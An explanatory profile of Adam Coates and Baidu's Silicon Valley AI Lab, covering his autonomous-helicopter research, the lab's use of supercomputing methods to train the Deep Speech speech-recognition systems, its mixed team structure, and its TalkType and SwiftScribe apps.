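# Adam Coates and the research philosophy of Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab

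## Who is Adam Coates, and what was the lab he led?

Adam Coates is a computer scientist who led Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab (SVAIL) from its opening in May 2014 until September 2017. Baidu runs the largest search engine in China, and SVAIL, in Sunnyvale, California, was one of the labs of its research division, Baidu Research. The lab worked on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. These are programs made of many layers of simple arithmetic that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

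Coates matters mainly because leading SVAIL gave him the staff and hardware to test his ideas about deep learning. He thought the field should borrow the methods of supercomputing, and that the engineers who tune the machines should work on the same team as the researchers who design the algorithms. He also thought speech recognition systems did worse than human listeners mostly because they lacked data and computing power. The lab's main products were two such systems, Deep Speech (December 2014) and Deep Speech 2 (December 2015). Andrew Ng, who brought Coates to Baidu, and colleagues such as Bryan Catanzaro and Greg Diamos shared much of this philosophy.

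### Helicopters, Stanford and Indiana

Coates grew up in Calistoga, a small resort town in California's Napa Valley, where his father worked as a contractor. He told Kruse (2017), in *E112*, an episode of the Flyover Labs podcast, that he liked building things as a child and took to computers because they let him build on a larger scale than a hammer and nails did. In high school he learned to fly remote-controlled helicopters, a hobby that led to his career.

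Coates entered Stanford University in 2000, planning to get a bachelor's degree and then a job. A professor persuaded him to take an introductory course in artificial intelligence taught by Andrew Ng. Before dropping the course, Coates contacted Ng, who had a project to make helicopters fly themselves. MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014) dates their first conversation to 2002; Coates remembers starting work on the helicopters in 2003 or 2004. He stayed at Stanford for a master's degree and a doctorate, and he and Ng kept writing papers together for more than a decade.

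Nobody can write down the instructions for flipping a helicopter in the air, because the aerodynamics are too messy. For example, a hovering helicopter sets up a column of air moving down through its rotor, and if it then descends straight down at just the wrong speed, its behaviour turns chaotic. So the team worked from recordings of flights. A human pilot flew the helicopter through many unusual situations, and the computer used the data to learn a model that predicts the range of things that may happen next, given the helicopter's state and the movements of its controls. Then an expert flew the desired manoeuvre several times.

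None of those demonstrations was perfect, but Coates explained to Kruse that a computer makes odd mistakes when it tries to fly a geometrically perfect loop, which momentum and airflow make all but impossible. A handful of imperfect human loops is a better guide, because the pilot probably intended whatever stays the same from one flight to the next, and the variations are probably errors. Strickland (2008), in *Helicopters Learn to Fly Themselves by Studying an Expert Pilot*, called the result an "ideal trajectory", which the helicopter then flew on its own. A good loop turned out to be almost a circle, flown faster in some parts than in others, which would have been hard to code by hand.

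The researchers called this apprenticeship learning. A 2008 paper on it, with Coates as first author, won an award for best application paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) brought the work together in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* and reported the first autonomous execution of a wide range of manoeuvres. One of them was "chaos", which many pilots consider the hardest. The helicopter learned chaos even though the expert had demonstrated only flips in place. In *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008), Pieter Abbeel mentioned searching for land mines and mapping wildfires as practical uses.

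Coates learned more about programming than about aircraft from the project. He told Kruse that he still could not write the instructions for a flip, but he could write software that learned one. He later made the same case about speech, where people had been writing rules for sounds and words by hand.

His doctoral research moved away from flight. On his Stanford homepage, Coates lists work on household robots, object detection and reading signs in photographs, and a 2012 thesis, *Demystifying Unsupervised Feature Learning*, about networks that find patterns in data without being given the right answers. He was then a visiting scholar at Indiana University in Bloomington, where he learned the basics of supercomputing. He was also a postdoctoral researcher in Ng's group at Stanford, where in 2013 he led the building of a very large neural network on a small cluster of graphics chips. The homepage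 gives no dates for either post. When Ng left for Baidu in 2014, Coates went with him.

### The founding of the lab

Baidu (2014) announced on 16 May 2014 that Ng, who had founded Google's deep learning team and co-founded the online education company Coursera, would become its chief scientist. He would run Baidu Research, which then consisted of SVAIL and two labs in Beijing, one for deep learning and one for big data. The announcement, made at the opening of Baidu's new research and development centre in Sunnyvale, did not mention Coates. Five days later Simonite (2014), in *Three Questions with the Man Leading Baidu’s New AI Effort*, introduced him as the person who "leads research at the new lab".

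Later interviewers call him the lab's director, but he may not have had that title at first. In December 2014, Baidu Research (2014) wrote only that he led the lab. The earliest traceable use of the title is his own, in an interview with the conference organiser RE-WORK around January 2016. But Emerj, a market research company, wrote in a profile published in April 2016 that Baidu had hired him as director. No source dates a change of title, and there may not have been one.

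The $300 million cited in press reports of the opening was meant for more than Coates's lab. Time reported it as an investment in a Silicon Valley centre with 200 staff, and the San Jose Mercury News, in *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup*, also wrote of up to 200 employees. By August, MIT Technology Review had reported more precisely that Baidu planned to spend the money over five years on the lab and a development office on the same floor. Ng wanted the lab itself to have 70 researchers and engineers by the end of 2015. How much of the $300 million SVAIL received, or whether Baidu spent it all, is not on the public record.

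The lab stayed smaller than Ng had planned. In February 2017, more than a year after his target date, Tech in Asia's *Making 'Her' a reality* (2017) reported that it had about 50 employees in an inconspicuous one-storey building. Crowe (2017), in *Baidu AI Leader Andrew Ng Resigns*, wrote that the Silicon Valley lab had more than 1,300 people, but that was roughly the size of Baidu's whole AI group. In the farewell post that Quartz quoted, Ng counted 300 people in Baidu Research. SVAIL was therefore about a sixth of the research division and a far smaller part of the company's AI staff.

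The clearest reason for putting a lab in California was recruitment. Baidu had opened a small lab in the region in 2013, but Yong Liu, who was briefly a director of partnerships there, told MIT Technology Review that all of its roughly 30 senior engineers and scientists were Chinese. He thought this defeated the purpose of being there. Baidu's leaders agreed and hoped that Ng and Coates would attract a wider range of people. One early recruit was Catanzaro, from the chipmaker Nvidia. Baidu also wanted half of its revenue to come from outside China by 2020, and many people in the West had barely heard of the company.

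When Simonite asked him in *35 Innovators Under 35* in 2015, Coates himself gave an answer that had more to do with pace. He said Chinese technology companies had to go from nothing to the state of the art very quickly, and Silicon Valley was full of people with product experience who had not thought of applying it to AI. Two years later he described another advantage to Tech in Asia. The Beijing team worked closely with Baidu's business units, while his own team, across the Pacific from the products, was free to think about closing the gap between machines and human listeners. That may well have been true, but he described this benefit after nearly three years of running the lab, and nobody gave it as a reason in 2014.

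### From learning alone to learning from transcripts

The lab's initial research programme was different from the one that made its name. Ng told Davis (2014), in *Baidu gets ex-Google scientist Ng in race for AI research*, that the Sunnyvale centre would concentrate on "untagged data", because people learn most things by looking around and not by having a parent name every object. Coates said similar things that summer, and learning from untagged data was the subject of his thesis. But the first technology the lab seriously pursued was speech recognition, and it built its system using large amounts of tagged data.

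Suppose someone in a noisy kitchen tells a phone, "please call my mother at seven". In *supervised learning*, the network receives the recording together with the correct sentence, typed out by a person. The network guesses the sentence, and the training program measures how far the guess is from the typed version. The program then slightly adjusts the network's *parameters*, the numbers that determine what the network does with a sound, so that the next guess is a little closer. Older sources often call these parameters "connections". The program repeats this process over thousands of hours of audio. Coates told the start-up investor Y Combinator (2017) in a podcast interview that somebody has to supply the transcripts, and that 10,000 hours of them can cost a great deal.

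In *unsupervised learning*, the network would get the kitchen recording and many others like it, but no sentences to show which stretch of sound is "mother". It could only look for regularities, such as sounds that tend to follow one another. Coates hoped that a network might learn the mechanics of speech this way and then need far fewer transcripts for each new language. In 2016 he told Emerj that researchers were making real progress on the problem but that "no one has really cracked it". Supervised learning was the method that worked for SVAIL's speech systems.

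The lab also departed from the way engineers had been building speech recognisers. A traditional system was a chain of parts. One part broke the audio into basic units of sound, and another, the decoder, worked out which words those sounds could represent. Specialists used expert knowledge to tune each part, and for Mandarin they also had to plan for the tones. In *end-to-end speech recognition*, a single network learns to turn audio into text and replaces most of the chain. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) reported in *Deep Speech* that their system needed no hand-designed components for background noise, echo or differences between speakers. The network handles noise because it has trained on a great deal of noisy speech.

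To compare such systems, researchers use the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If the phone writes "please call my brother seven", one of the six spoken words is wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 2/6, or 33%. Baidu Research reported a rate of 16.5% for the first Deep Speech on Switchboard Hub5'00, a widely used test of telephone conversations. This was better than any previously published result, but about one error in every six words was still far too many for a reliable transcript.

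All this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. One operation on decimal numbers is a *FLOP*, and a machine's speed is the number of these it completes per second, written FLOP/s. A training run that needs 10 exaFLOP, or 10^19 operations, would take ten million seconds, nearly four months, on a chip that sustains one teraFLOP/s (10^12 operations per second). A hundred such chips that shared the work perfectly would finish in about 28 hours. SVAIL used *GPUs*, graphics processing units, which do many calculations in parallel. Getting them to share the work without standing idle takes *high-performance computing* (HPC), the craft of running tightly connected machines in step on one problem. SVAIL needed this because in 2014 a new speech model could take a week or more to train, and Ng wanted to halve that time.

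### The departures of 2017 and after

Ng announced in March 2017 that he was leaving Baidu. The company's share price fell by nearly 3% within hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *Baidu’s Plan for Artificial Intelligence without Andrew Ng* (2017). Baidu placed its AI groups under Haifeng Wang, who reported to the chief operating officer, Qi Lu. Baidu had already made Yuanqing Lin, of the Beijing deep learning lab, head of Baidu Research on 8 March, the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported. The company still planned to expand in California, and that same month it announced plans for a second lab there, devoted mainly to self-driving cars.

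Coates stayed on for some months. The Y Combinator interview, published on 11 August, still presents him as director. On 13 September, SiliconANGLE's *Baidu loses the director of its Silicon Valley AI lab* (2017) reported that he had removed the position from his LinkedIn profile and that an unnamed Baidu insider had confirmed his exit to TechCrunch. According to TechNode, neither Coates nor Baidu would comment, so his exact last day and his reasons for leaving are unknown. Lin left the following month to start his own company.

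Less is documented about his career after that. EM360Tech, a business technology site, describes Coates in an undated profile as an operating partner at Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and quotes his LinkedIn page, where he said he was looking for companies "to make AI that matters". The evidence that he later worked at Apple is weaker. An unsigned entry in an online directory, AI Tool Guru's *Adams Coates*, which misspells his first name, lists him as a director there. The entry switches at one point from "he" to "my doctoral studies", so whoever compiled it probably adapted a biography that Coates had written himself, which makes the claim more credible. But no traceable statement from Apple or Coates confirms the job, when it began or what it involved. Where he works in 2026 cannot be established.

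## Why did Coates want to train neural networks on supercomputers?

Coates wanted supercomputers mainly because they would let researchers try more ideas. Nobody can work out on paper which neural network will do a job best, so a researcher trains one, studies its mistakes, changes something and trains another. He told Kruse that if each run takes six months, most research cannot make progress because researchers wait too long to learn whether an idea works. insideHPC's *Bryan Catanzaro on HPC and Deep Learning at SC15* (2015) reports that Catanzaro made the same point to supercomputing specialists at the SC15 conference.

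In September 2016 Coates put numbers on the problem in *Deep Learning for Speech Recognition*, a talk at the Bay Area Deep Learning School. Coates and Rao (2017), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, a later copy of the slides, estimated the least arithmetic that one training run of Deep Speech 2 needs:

100 million connections × 100 slices of audio per recording × 10 million recordings × 20 passes through the data × 3 × 2 = 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or 12 exaFLOP

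The 3 covers running the network forwards, running it backwards to trace the errors, and updating the parameters. The 2 covers the one multiplication and one addition that every connection requires. Coates said that a single Titan X, a graphics card that sold for about $1,000, would need about a month for this. That was a little optimistic because it assumes 4.6 teraFLOP/s. SVAIL usually got about 3 out of the card, at which rate the job would take more than six weeks. He thought a month might be tolerable for the final run of a design that already worked, but it was too slow for someone who wanted to test many designs quickly on a new problem. A server with eight of these cards would cut the time to less than a week. To go much faster, a lab had to connect several servers, and then the network between them also affected the training time.

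### The trouble with the cloud

A 2012 experiment at Google set Coates thinking. Ng and his colleagues there trained a network with about a billion parameters on 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines. They gave it unlabeled images from YouTube videos, and parts of the network learned to respond to faces and cats. Coates told Kruse he remembered asking friends what the rest of them were supposed to do, since none of them had 1,000 machines to tie up for weeks.

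Coates came to think that Google had used the wrong kind of machine. Internet companies built their data centres for jobs that split up easily, such as web search. Each computer searches its own share of the data or serves its own users, exchanging little with the others until they combine their short lists of results. But when many computers train one neural network, each repeatedly needs numbers that the others have just calculated. If the connections between them are slow, expensive chips sit idle waiting for data.

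In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) gave an example in which every GPU holds a full copy of a network with 250 million parameters and works on different images. After each batch of images, the GPUs have to combine their *gradients*, the lists of how much to adjust each parameter. At four bytes per parameter, a gradient takes up 1 GB, or 8 gigabits. Ordinary Ethernet, at one gigabit per second, needs at least 8 seconds to send it to another machine. InfiniBand, a type of connection common in supercomputers, could carry up to 56 gigabits per second on the team's hardware, which cuts the time to about 0.14 seconds.

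The calculation itself took only milliseconds per image. At 5 milliseconds each, for example, a batch of 96 images would keep a GPU busy for about half a second. The GPU would then spend about 94% of its time waiting with Ethernet, and less than a quarter with InfiniBand.

Coates learned how supercomputer users dealt with such problems from Geoffrey Fox, a senior faculty member at Indiana University. Most of the computation in deep learning is multiplying large matrices, or grids of numbers, which physicists and chemists had long done on supercomputers. When Coates described his difficulties, Fox replied that his field had solved them "40 years ago, but nobody cared back then". Coates concluded that this knowledge had lacked an application big enough to require it. The 2013 paper thanks Fox in its acknowledgements.

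Not everyone at Google agreed that the cloud was a poor fit. In *The Hot Yet Little-Known Trend That'll Supercharge AI* (2015), the blog We Need More Science's repost of a Wired article, Ng complained that when you use 1,000 servers at a time, one breaks down every day and slows the calculation. Greg Corrado, a research scientist at Google, answered that the company had designed its system, DistBelief, so that its researchers would not notice a failure. DistBelief divided the job among hundreds of small clusters, each of which made gradual adjustments to a shared model. Corrado had worked both ways and called the choice "a matter of taste, company culture, and available resources".

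That is a fair answer for a company that already owns the data centres, but it does not help a university group that has to buy its own machines. It also does not address how much of the hardware's power goes to waste, which was Coates's main complaint. By then the two sides also disagreed less about which chip to use, because Google and Facebook were both using GPUs.

### The 2013 cluster

Coates built his alternative at Stanford with Ng, Catanzaro and three others. COTS stands for "commodity off-the-shelf", meaning anyone could buy the parts. The full cluster had 16 servers, each with four Nvidia GTX 680 gaming cards and an InfiniBand adapter. The group stopped at four cards per server because they expected that using more than four, or perhaps eight, would leave a server short of power, cooling and CPU time.

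The first problem was memory. The largest network they wanted to train had 11.2 billion parameters, which take up about 45 GB, and each GPU had only 4 GB. So they divided the network among the GPUs, a method called *model parallelism*. For example, with four GPUs and a 200-by-200-pixel picture, each GPU handles one quarter of the picture and the artificial neurons that process that quarter. All four work on the same batch of pictures at the same time.

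This worked because each neuron in their network took input from only a small window of the picture. Most neurons' inputs were already on their own GPU. A neuron near the edge of its quarter also needed some pixels from the neighboring quarter, so the GPUs exchanged those border regions and never had to send each other the whole list of parameters. But they had to make this exchange at every layer, and Ethernet was still too slow for that.

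Keeping track of the swaps by hand was messy, so the group wrote software in which each GPU registers the region it will fill with results and the region it needs to read. The software compares these regions and sends each GPU the data it needs. The rest of the program can then run almost as if there were only one GPU.

The second problem was that the GPUs ran far below their potential. GPUs are most efficient at multiplying dense matrices, in which nearly every entry is nonzero. But when each neuron connects only to its own small window of the input, the matrix of connections is mostly zeros. The group's first code ran at 300 billion operations per second on chips capable of more than a trillion.

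They solved this by arranging the network's neurons in blocks and making every neuron in a block take input from the same window. The program could then collect a block's connections into a small dense matrix and multiply it by the contents of that window for all 96 pictures in the batch. Speed rose to between 702 and 885 billion operations per second, depending on the operation, while a standard routine for dense matrices reached 1,080 billion on the same card. This solution would have been hard to find without knowing both the chip and the learning algorithm.

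Coates and colleagues repeated part of Google's experiment with three of these servers (12 GPUs), where Google had used 1,000 machines. They trained a network with 1.8 billion parameters in a few days. The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the cost of Google's equipment at around $1 million and that of the Stanford system at around $20,000. The $20,000 probably refers to the three-server system. The article went on to describe the 16-server cluster, but that cluster's 64 GPUs alone would have cost about $32,000 at their launch price of about $500 each.

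It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from the supercomputing methods. Coates told Wired that GPUs were a lot faster to begin with and that a small, tightly integrated system brought further savings. The paper doesn't report a run with the same GPUs over ordinary Ethernet, which would have separated the two effects.

The full cluster trained the network with 11.2 billion parameters, more than six times the size of the largest earlier one. Each update used a batch of 96 pictures and took less than 0.6 seconds, so one pass through 10 million pictures took about 17 hours. Training needed roughly four passes, or about three days. The group also timed networks of different sizes on 1 to 64 GPUs. Adding GPUs made the large networks run much faster but helped the small ones little, because a small network has less arithmetic to divide up and the time spent on communication soon outweighs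 the time the extra GPUs save.

However, the bigger network scored lower on recognition tests. The group looked for the single neuron in each network that was best at telling pictures of faces from other pictures, and did the same for upper bodies and cats. Guessing would have scored 64.7%. The best face neuron scored 88.2% in the network with 1.8 billion parameters and 86.5% in the one with 11.2 billion. Scores fell from 80.2% to 74.5% for upper bodies and from 73.0% to 69.4% for cats.

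This surprised Coates and colleagues, who admitted that they had not yet found a design that made good use of the extra size. The best single neuron is a narrow measure of what a whole network has learned. Both networks also learned from the same 10 million YouTube thumbnails, so the experiment didn't test a bigger network with correspondingly more data. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that size alone improves results. The cluster did show that a small group could afford to run this kind of experiment.

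### Sixteen GPUs for speech

At SVAIL, Coates and his colleagues applied the same thinking to speech. The training system described in *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) divided the work differently from the Stanford cluster. The speech networks had tens of millions of parameters instead of billions. A network with 70 million parameters takes up about 280 MB, and a Titan X GPU has 12 GB of memory, so each GPU could hold a complete copy of the network. The system divided the recordings among the GPUs instead, which is called *data parallelism*.

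In a typical run, eight GPUs shared a batch of 512 recordings. Each GPU calculated a gradient from 64 of them. The system added up the eight gradients and sent the total to every GPU, and each GPU used it to make the same change to its own copy of the network. This update is *synchronous* because no GPU starts the next batch until all have finished.

Google's DistBelief used asynchronous updates, in which each machine sends its changes to a central store when it is ready. No machine has to wait for the slowest one, but the result depends on the order in which the changes arrive, so two identical runs can end differently. SVAIL's runs were repeatable, which was very useful for finding mistakes, because when the same run gave two different answers, there was often a serious bug.

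The step that adds up the gradients and returns the total to every GPU is called *all-reduce*. SVAIL used a known method that arranges the GPUs in a ring, because sending all the gradients to one GPU would make that GPU a bottleneck. With eight GPUs, each one cuts its 280 MB gradient into eight pieces of 35 MB. In each of the first seven steps, every GPU passes one piece to the next GPU in the ring, which adds its own numbers for that piece. Each GPU then holds the finished total for one piece, and in seven more steps the GPUs pass these totals around the ring until every GPU has all of them.

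By then, each GPU has sent 14 pieces, or 490 MB. With 16 GPUs, each would send 525 MB, only slightly more, so the method suits large groups of machines.

The algorithm came from supercomputing, where the problem may have been solved decades earlier, but the existing software was slow on a server full of GPUs. OpenMPI, a standard package for passing messages between processors, spent almost 14 hours on all-reduce during a single pass through the English data on eight GPUs. SVAIL wrote its own version, which avoided needless copying between the GPUs and the main processor's memory and took 41 minutes. This made whole training runs on 8 or 16 GPUs 2.5 times as fast.

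The lab found other delays that had little to do with neural networks. To train on a recording and its transcript, the program has to consider all the ways the letters could line up with the sound, since nobody has marked where each letter begins. SVAIL had been doing this calculation, known as CTC, on the main processor. Moving it to the GPUs saved 95 minutes per pass through the English data. The lab later released the code as Warp-CTC, its first open-source software, as Coates told RE-WORK. The operating system was also slow to allocate large blocks of memory, which at worst more than halved the speed, so the team used its own memory manager instead.

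Together these changes let the system sustain about 50 teraFLOP/s on 16 GPUs, roughly half their theoretical peak. Training a model took three to five days, compared with three to six weeks on a single GPU. Three to five days at that speed comes to 13 to 22 exaFLOP, a little above the minimum Coates calculated in his talk. Amodei and colleagues reported that the new system was seven times as fast as the one used for the first Deep Speech.

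Catanzaro was proud of reaching half of the theoretical maximum. In the week SVAIL announced Deep Speech 2, he told The Next Platform that most complete scientific programs do not perform that well. He described an "HPC philosophy" in which engineers work out the theoretical limit of a machine, measure how close they are to it, and use the gap to decide what to fix next. By that standard he considered deep learning an extreme case of supercomputing, even though it uses less precise arithmetic than most scientific work and solves none of the usual equations of physics.

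The lab chose its hardware in a similar way. Some people doubted that a server's main processors could keep up with eight GPUs, a worry that had limited the Stanford machines to four, but the team tried eight and it worked. They also switched to a newer generation of Nvidia chips, on which their matrix multiplications reached close to 95% of peak speed, up from at most 75% on the old ones.

In his 2016 talk, Coates gave students a simple version of the same method. He told them to calculate how long a training run would take if the GPU ran at full speed, which his lab called the "speed of light", and to be suspicious if the real run took much longer. One of Nvidia's own software libraries had slowed down by a factor of two or three for certain batch sizes. Putting short and long recordings in the same batch was another common source of waste. The program pads the short recordings with silence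 to match the longest, so perhaps half of its computation goes into processing silence. Sorting the recordings by length avoids most of this.

### How far could it stretch?

Coates told the students that SVAIL's software got proportionally faster up to 64 GPUs. Amodei and colleagues reported nearly the same, but in their tests the batch grew with the number of GPUs, so that each GPU always had 64 recordings. A very large batch can make a network learn less well. Coates and Rao thought that batches of up to 1,024 recordings were useful and wanted at least 64 on each GPU, which allows at most 16 GPUs, also the most that the lab normally used to train one model. At that point the learning algorithm limited the speed more than the connections between GPUs did.

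Greg Diamos, one of Coates's colleagues, later described a bigger run in a Stanford seminar, listed under his name in Class Central's *Stanford Seminar*. According to the abstract of the talk, *HPC Opportunities in Deep Learning*, SVAIL had sustained 250 teraFLOP/s while training a single model on 128 GPUs. That was five times the speed of the Deep Speech 2 system, but it took eight times as many GPUs, so the speed per GPU fell from about 3 teraFLOP/s to about 2. The abstract does not explain the drop, though it mentions "straightforward improvements" that should increase performance.

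Moving data is still one of the main difficulties. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon name data movement and energy as the dominant constraints, ahead of peak chip speed, in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, a paper on scientific computing in the age of generative AI. How large the machines need to be is less settled. In 2025 Glenn Lockwood, then at Microsoft, told the Salishan supercomputing meeting about the massive scale of the machines that companies were building for AI. A year later he returned with a talk called *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026). Coates's own argument had been about how tightly the machines were connected, and his first demonstration used three.

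## Why did the lab put systems engineers, researchers and product staff in one team?

Coates put these people in one team because he wanted the lab's research to reach users, and he thought specialists working separately would stop well before that point. He told Simonite in 2015 that the lab's mission was to create technology that would affect at least 100 million people. The number probably came from Ng, who had told MIT Technology Review in 2014 that his own mission at Baidu was the same.

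Coates chose speech recognition because many people in China and other developing economies first connected to the internet through a phone, and often had no laptop to use when the small screen became awkward. He told RE•WORK that these users demanded much more of their phones than he did of his. He also expected many future devices to have no screen. He counted everyone who might use speech across many products toward the target of 100 million people, so no single app had to reach that many.

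### Five teams and the last few percent

In May 2017, Coates described five teams to Kruse. One worked on speech recognition and another on text-to-speech. The high-performance computing team made training faster and worked out how to run finished models on servers. A product team built apps and studied what frustrated users, and an applied machine learning team adapted new research, from inside and outside the lab, for use in products.

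Coates's main argument for this mix was that getting something 90% working had become easy, but getting it to 99% was still "unbelievably hard". His example was text-to-speech, where a program has to work out how to pronounce each written word, cut recordings into small pieces to learn from, and turn the pronunciations into sound. The same general deep learning methods gave a decent solution to each of these problems, but people would not mistake the resulting speech for a human voice.

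If a speech recogniser gets each word right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it transcribes only about a third of ten-word messages without a mistake. Raising its accuracy on each word to 99% raises that share to about nine in ten.

Coates thought closing that gap might require a new source of data, or new software to train on a much larger scale. It might also require changes to the interface, because people need to know when a device is listening, and the device has to detect when they have finished talking. A human listener understands at once when someone says "no, I meant this", but Coates said that none of the big companies' products handled corrections well. A researcher who looks only at word error rates won't notice such problems. Product staff will, but Coates told Y Combinator that they often can't say what to change in the algorithm.

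Coates therefore wanted people who could contribute to a research project, then think about GPUs and production servers, and then about users. He called them "full stack" machine learning engineers. Programmers use "full stack" for someone who can work on every layer of a website, from the database to the buttons. He still thought basic research needed specialists. Full-stack engineers were very hard to find, so the lab tried to train them, and it looked for recruits who were self-directed and willing to learn things far from their own field. He said nobody at the lab could guess what they would have to do in six months.

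When Y Combinator asked Coates what had influenced him, he cited startup books in general. He took from them the idea that a huge part of the work is learning. Engineers, himself included, want to start building, but he thought they should first ask what they don't yet know about the research and the product's future users.

### A network designed around its chips

The first Deep Speech network is the clearest case of systems knowledge changing the research. It has five layers, and four of them can process every moment of a recording at once. The other is a *recurrent* layer, whose output for each moment depends on its output for the moment before, so a GPU has to calculate the steps in order. It does this once forwards and once backwards, so that later sounds can help to identify earlier ones. Catanzaro wrote on NVIDIA's developer site in early 2015 that the recurrent layer took up about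 40% of the training time.

Hannun and colleagues used only one such layer for this reason. They also avoided LSTM (long short-term memory) units, which earlier researchers had used for speech. An LSTM unit has several "gates" that control what it stores, and the GPU must calculate them at every step. This adds little work per step, but no step can start until the previous one finishes, so the delays add up. Deep Speech's simpler units needed only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very well, and one easy operation on the result.

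The team then divided each recording between two GPUs. For a seven-second recording, the system cuts the audio into 700 slices and the network moves two slices at a time, which leaves 350 steps in each direction. The first GPU takes the first half of the recording and begins the forward pass, while the second takes the other half and begins the backward pass from the end. After 175 steps, both reach the midpoint and exchange their results for that one moment. The first GPU then finishes the backward pass, and the second finishes the forward pass.

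Giving each GPU one direction for the whole recording would have been simpler and would also have taken 350 steps. But the next layer needs the forward and backward results for each moment together, so the GPUs would have had to exchange results for at least 175 moments instead of one.

But a year later Amodei and colleagues wrote that a simple network with one recurrent layer could not exploit thousands of hours of speech, and Deep Speech 2 used seven recurrent layers. They also tested gated recurrent units, close relatives of LSTM units. Among networks of equal size with one recurrent layer, the gated version made 27% fewer word errors. The advantage disappeared in their largest networks, where simple units did slightly better and trained faster even with more layers. So the original design was a compromise that let the lab run many experiments on the machines it had in 2014, and the team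 dropped part of it once training became faster. Researchers who left the hardware to another department would probably have started with LSTM units and waited longer for each result.

### Warp-CTC

Warp-CTC is the lab's GPU version of CTC (connectionist temporal classification), the 2006 method for lining up letters with sound. For every slice of audio, the network gives a probability to each letter and to a "blank". If the word is "cat" and there are five slices, 28 sequences count as correct, including c-c-a-t-t and c-blank-a-a-t. CTC adds up their probabilities, and training increases the total.

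With 20 letters and 100 slices there are around 10^32 possibilities, far too many to list. But many of them begin the same way, so a program can add them up in a grid of about 4,000 cells, with a column for each slice. It has to fill the columns in order, because each depends on the one before. SVAIL's old code copied the network's output from the GPU to the main processor, then went through the cells there one at a time.

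The new code fills in a whole column of the grid at once on the GPU. Some cells in a column can't belong to any correct answer, but checking for them would slow the GPU down, so the code calculates them anyway and gets meaningless numbers. It later combines this grid with a second one, filled in from the end of the recording. Wherever one grid has a meaningless number, the other has a probability of zero, which cancels it. The Next Platform reported that the work drew on earlier methods for comparing DNA sequences in parallel.

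For English, the calculation became 29 times as fast, but whole training runs became only 10–20% shorter because CTC had been a small part of the total. Baidu Research released the code under an open-source licence on 14 January 2016. RE•WORK reported that it was up to 400 times faster than previous versions, which must refer to other groups' code, since the gain over SVAIL's own was much smaller. Other developers adopted it. Apache MXNet's *Using Baidu Warp-CTC with MXNet* explains how to use it with that deep learning framework and gives an example that reads text in images.

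Warp-CTC is weaker evidence for a mixed team than the design of the network, because it could be plugged in so easily. CTC is a well-defined calculation, so a good GPU programmer outside the team could have sped it up from a written description. Working in one team probably helped the lab notice that CTC was worth speeding up.

### Getting the model onto servers

Coates told Y Combinator that the lab's first research model was "horribly impractical for putting online". The team had chosen it for its test scores, but it had to process a whole recording before it could transcribe the beginning. In a product, users would have had to wait after they finished speaking. Coates said people can notice the difference between a delay of 50 or 100 milliseconds and one of 200.

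Part of the delay came from how GPUs work. During training they process many recordings together, but users' requests arrive one by one. To handle a single request, the GPU has to fetch the network's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic it does with them. If four requests are ready at once, it can fetch the parameters once and use them for all four. But waiting for a large group to form delays the response to the first user.

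SVAIL's solution was a program called Batch Dispatch. As soon as the GPU finishes one group of requests, it starts on whatever has arrived in the meantime, so the groups grow as the server gets busier. This uses the GPU less efficiently than waiting for full groups, but the lab found that it gave users the shortest delays. With 10 audio streams on one GPU, Amodei and colleagues reported that 98% of requests took no more than 67 milliseconds of computing time after the speaker had finished. In their detailed results, the figure is 70 milliseconds, with a median of 44. These times exclude sending data over the internet.

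The team also had to change the network, replacing the two-way recurrent layers with forward-only ones and adding a layer that looks a short way ahead. They stored the parameters as 16-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones, which halved the memory they took up. When the system searched for the best Mandarin transcript, it considered only the most likely characters at each step, never more than 40, instead of all 6,000 or so. This made that part of the search 150 times as fast.

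The deployed system was slightly less accurate than the research system. Near the end of their paper, Amodei and colleagues report that the research system got 5.81% of Mandarin characters wrong on a set of 2,000 recordings, and the deployed system 6.10%. That is 5% more errors, or about three extra wrong characters in every thousand. In the introduction, they wrote that they had found models they could deploy "with no significant loss in accuracy". The same week, Catanzaro told The Next Platform that there is always a little loss, which the article put at 5%. The two accounts almost certainly describe the same result. Most users wouldn't notice the difference, but "no significant loss" was a generous description.

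The lab later took the problem more seriously. In May 2017, *Reducing Bias in Production Speech Models* (Battenberg, Child et al.) reported that models which must answer quickly, using only the audio received so far, make errors that more data and bigger networks can't remove. A redesigned network cut error rates by up to 20%. Coates co-wrote the paper, and it supports his case for the mixed team better than Batch Dispatch does, because a product requirement revealed a research problem that the usual tests had hidden.

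Still, none of this proves that a mixed team works better than separate ones. Baidu didn't run a second lab with the same money and hardware that kept the three groups in different departments. SVAIL also had fast GPUs, talented recruits and a good deal of freedom from Baidu's business units, any of which could explain its speed. And the lab naturally published the collaborations that worked, so the papers and interviews would be unlikely to mention any that failed or wasted specialists' time.

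### Did the work reach 100 million people?

The product team's first public app was TalkType, an Android keyboard with a large microphone button in the middle and ordinary typing as the second choice. Baidu officially launched it on 3 October 2016, a few months after it appeared in the American app store (Baidu, 2016). By then, VentureBeat reported, the team had made the microphone wait longer before switching itself off, which is the kind of interface problem Coates had in mind. A reporter for Time tried the app briefly and found it about as accurate as Google's voice typing in most cases. Coates was surprised how quickly he got used to murmuring into his phone on the bus.

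SwiftScribe, which followed in 2017, was a free web app that drafted transcripts for people to correct. Tian Wu, its project manager, told VentureBeat that a professional usually needs four to six hours to transcribe an hour of audio, and that the app could cut this by 40%. DV Hardware's *Baidu shows AI-based transcribing tool* gives the going rate as about a dollar per minute of audio. At that rate, the time saved would raise a transcriptionist's pay from $10–15 an hour to about $17–25. The system could also learn from the corrections, so the app could give the lab transcripts it otherwise had to pay for.

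Wu hoped to turn SwiftScribe into a business, but there is no known report that this happened. There is also no public record of how many people used either app or what happened to the apps after Coates left.

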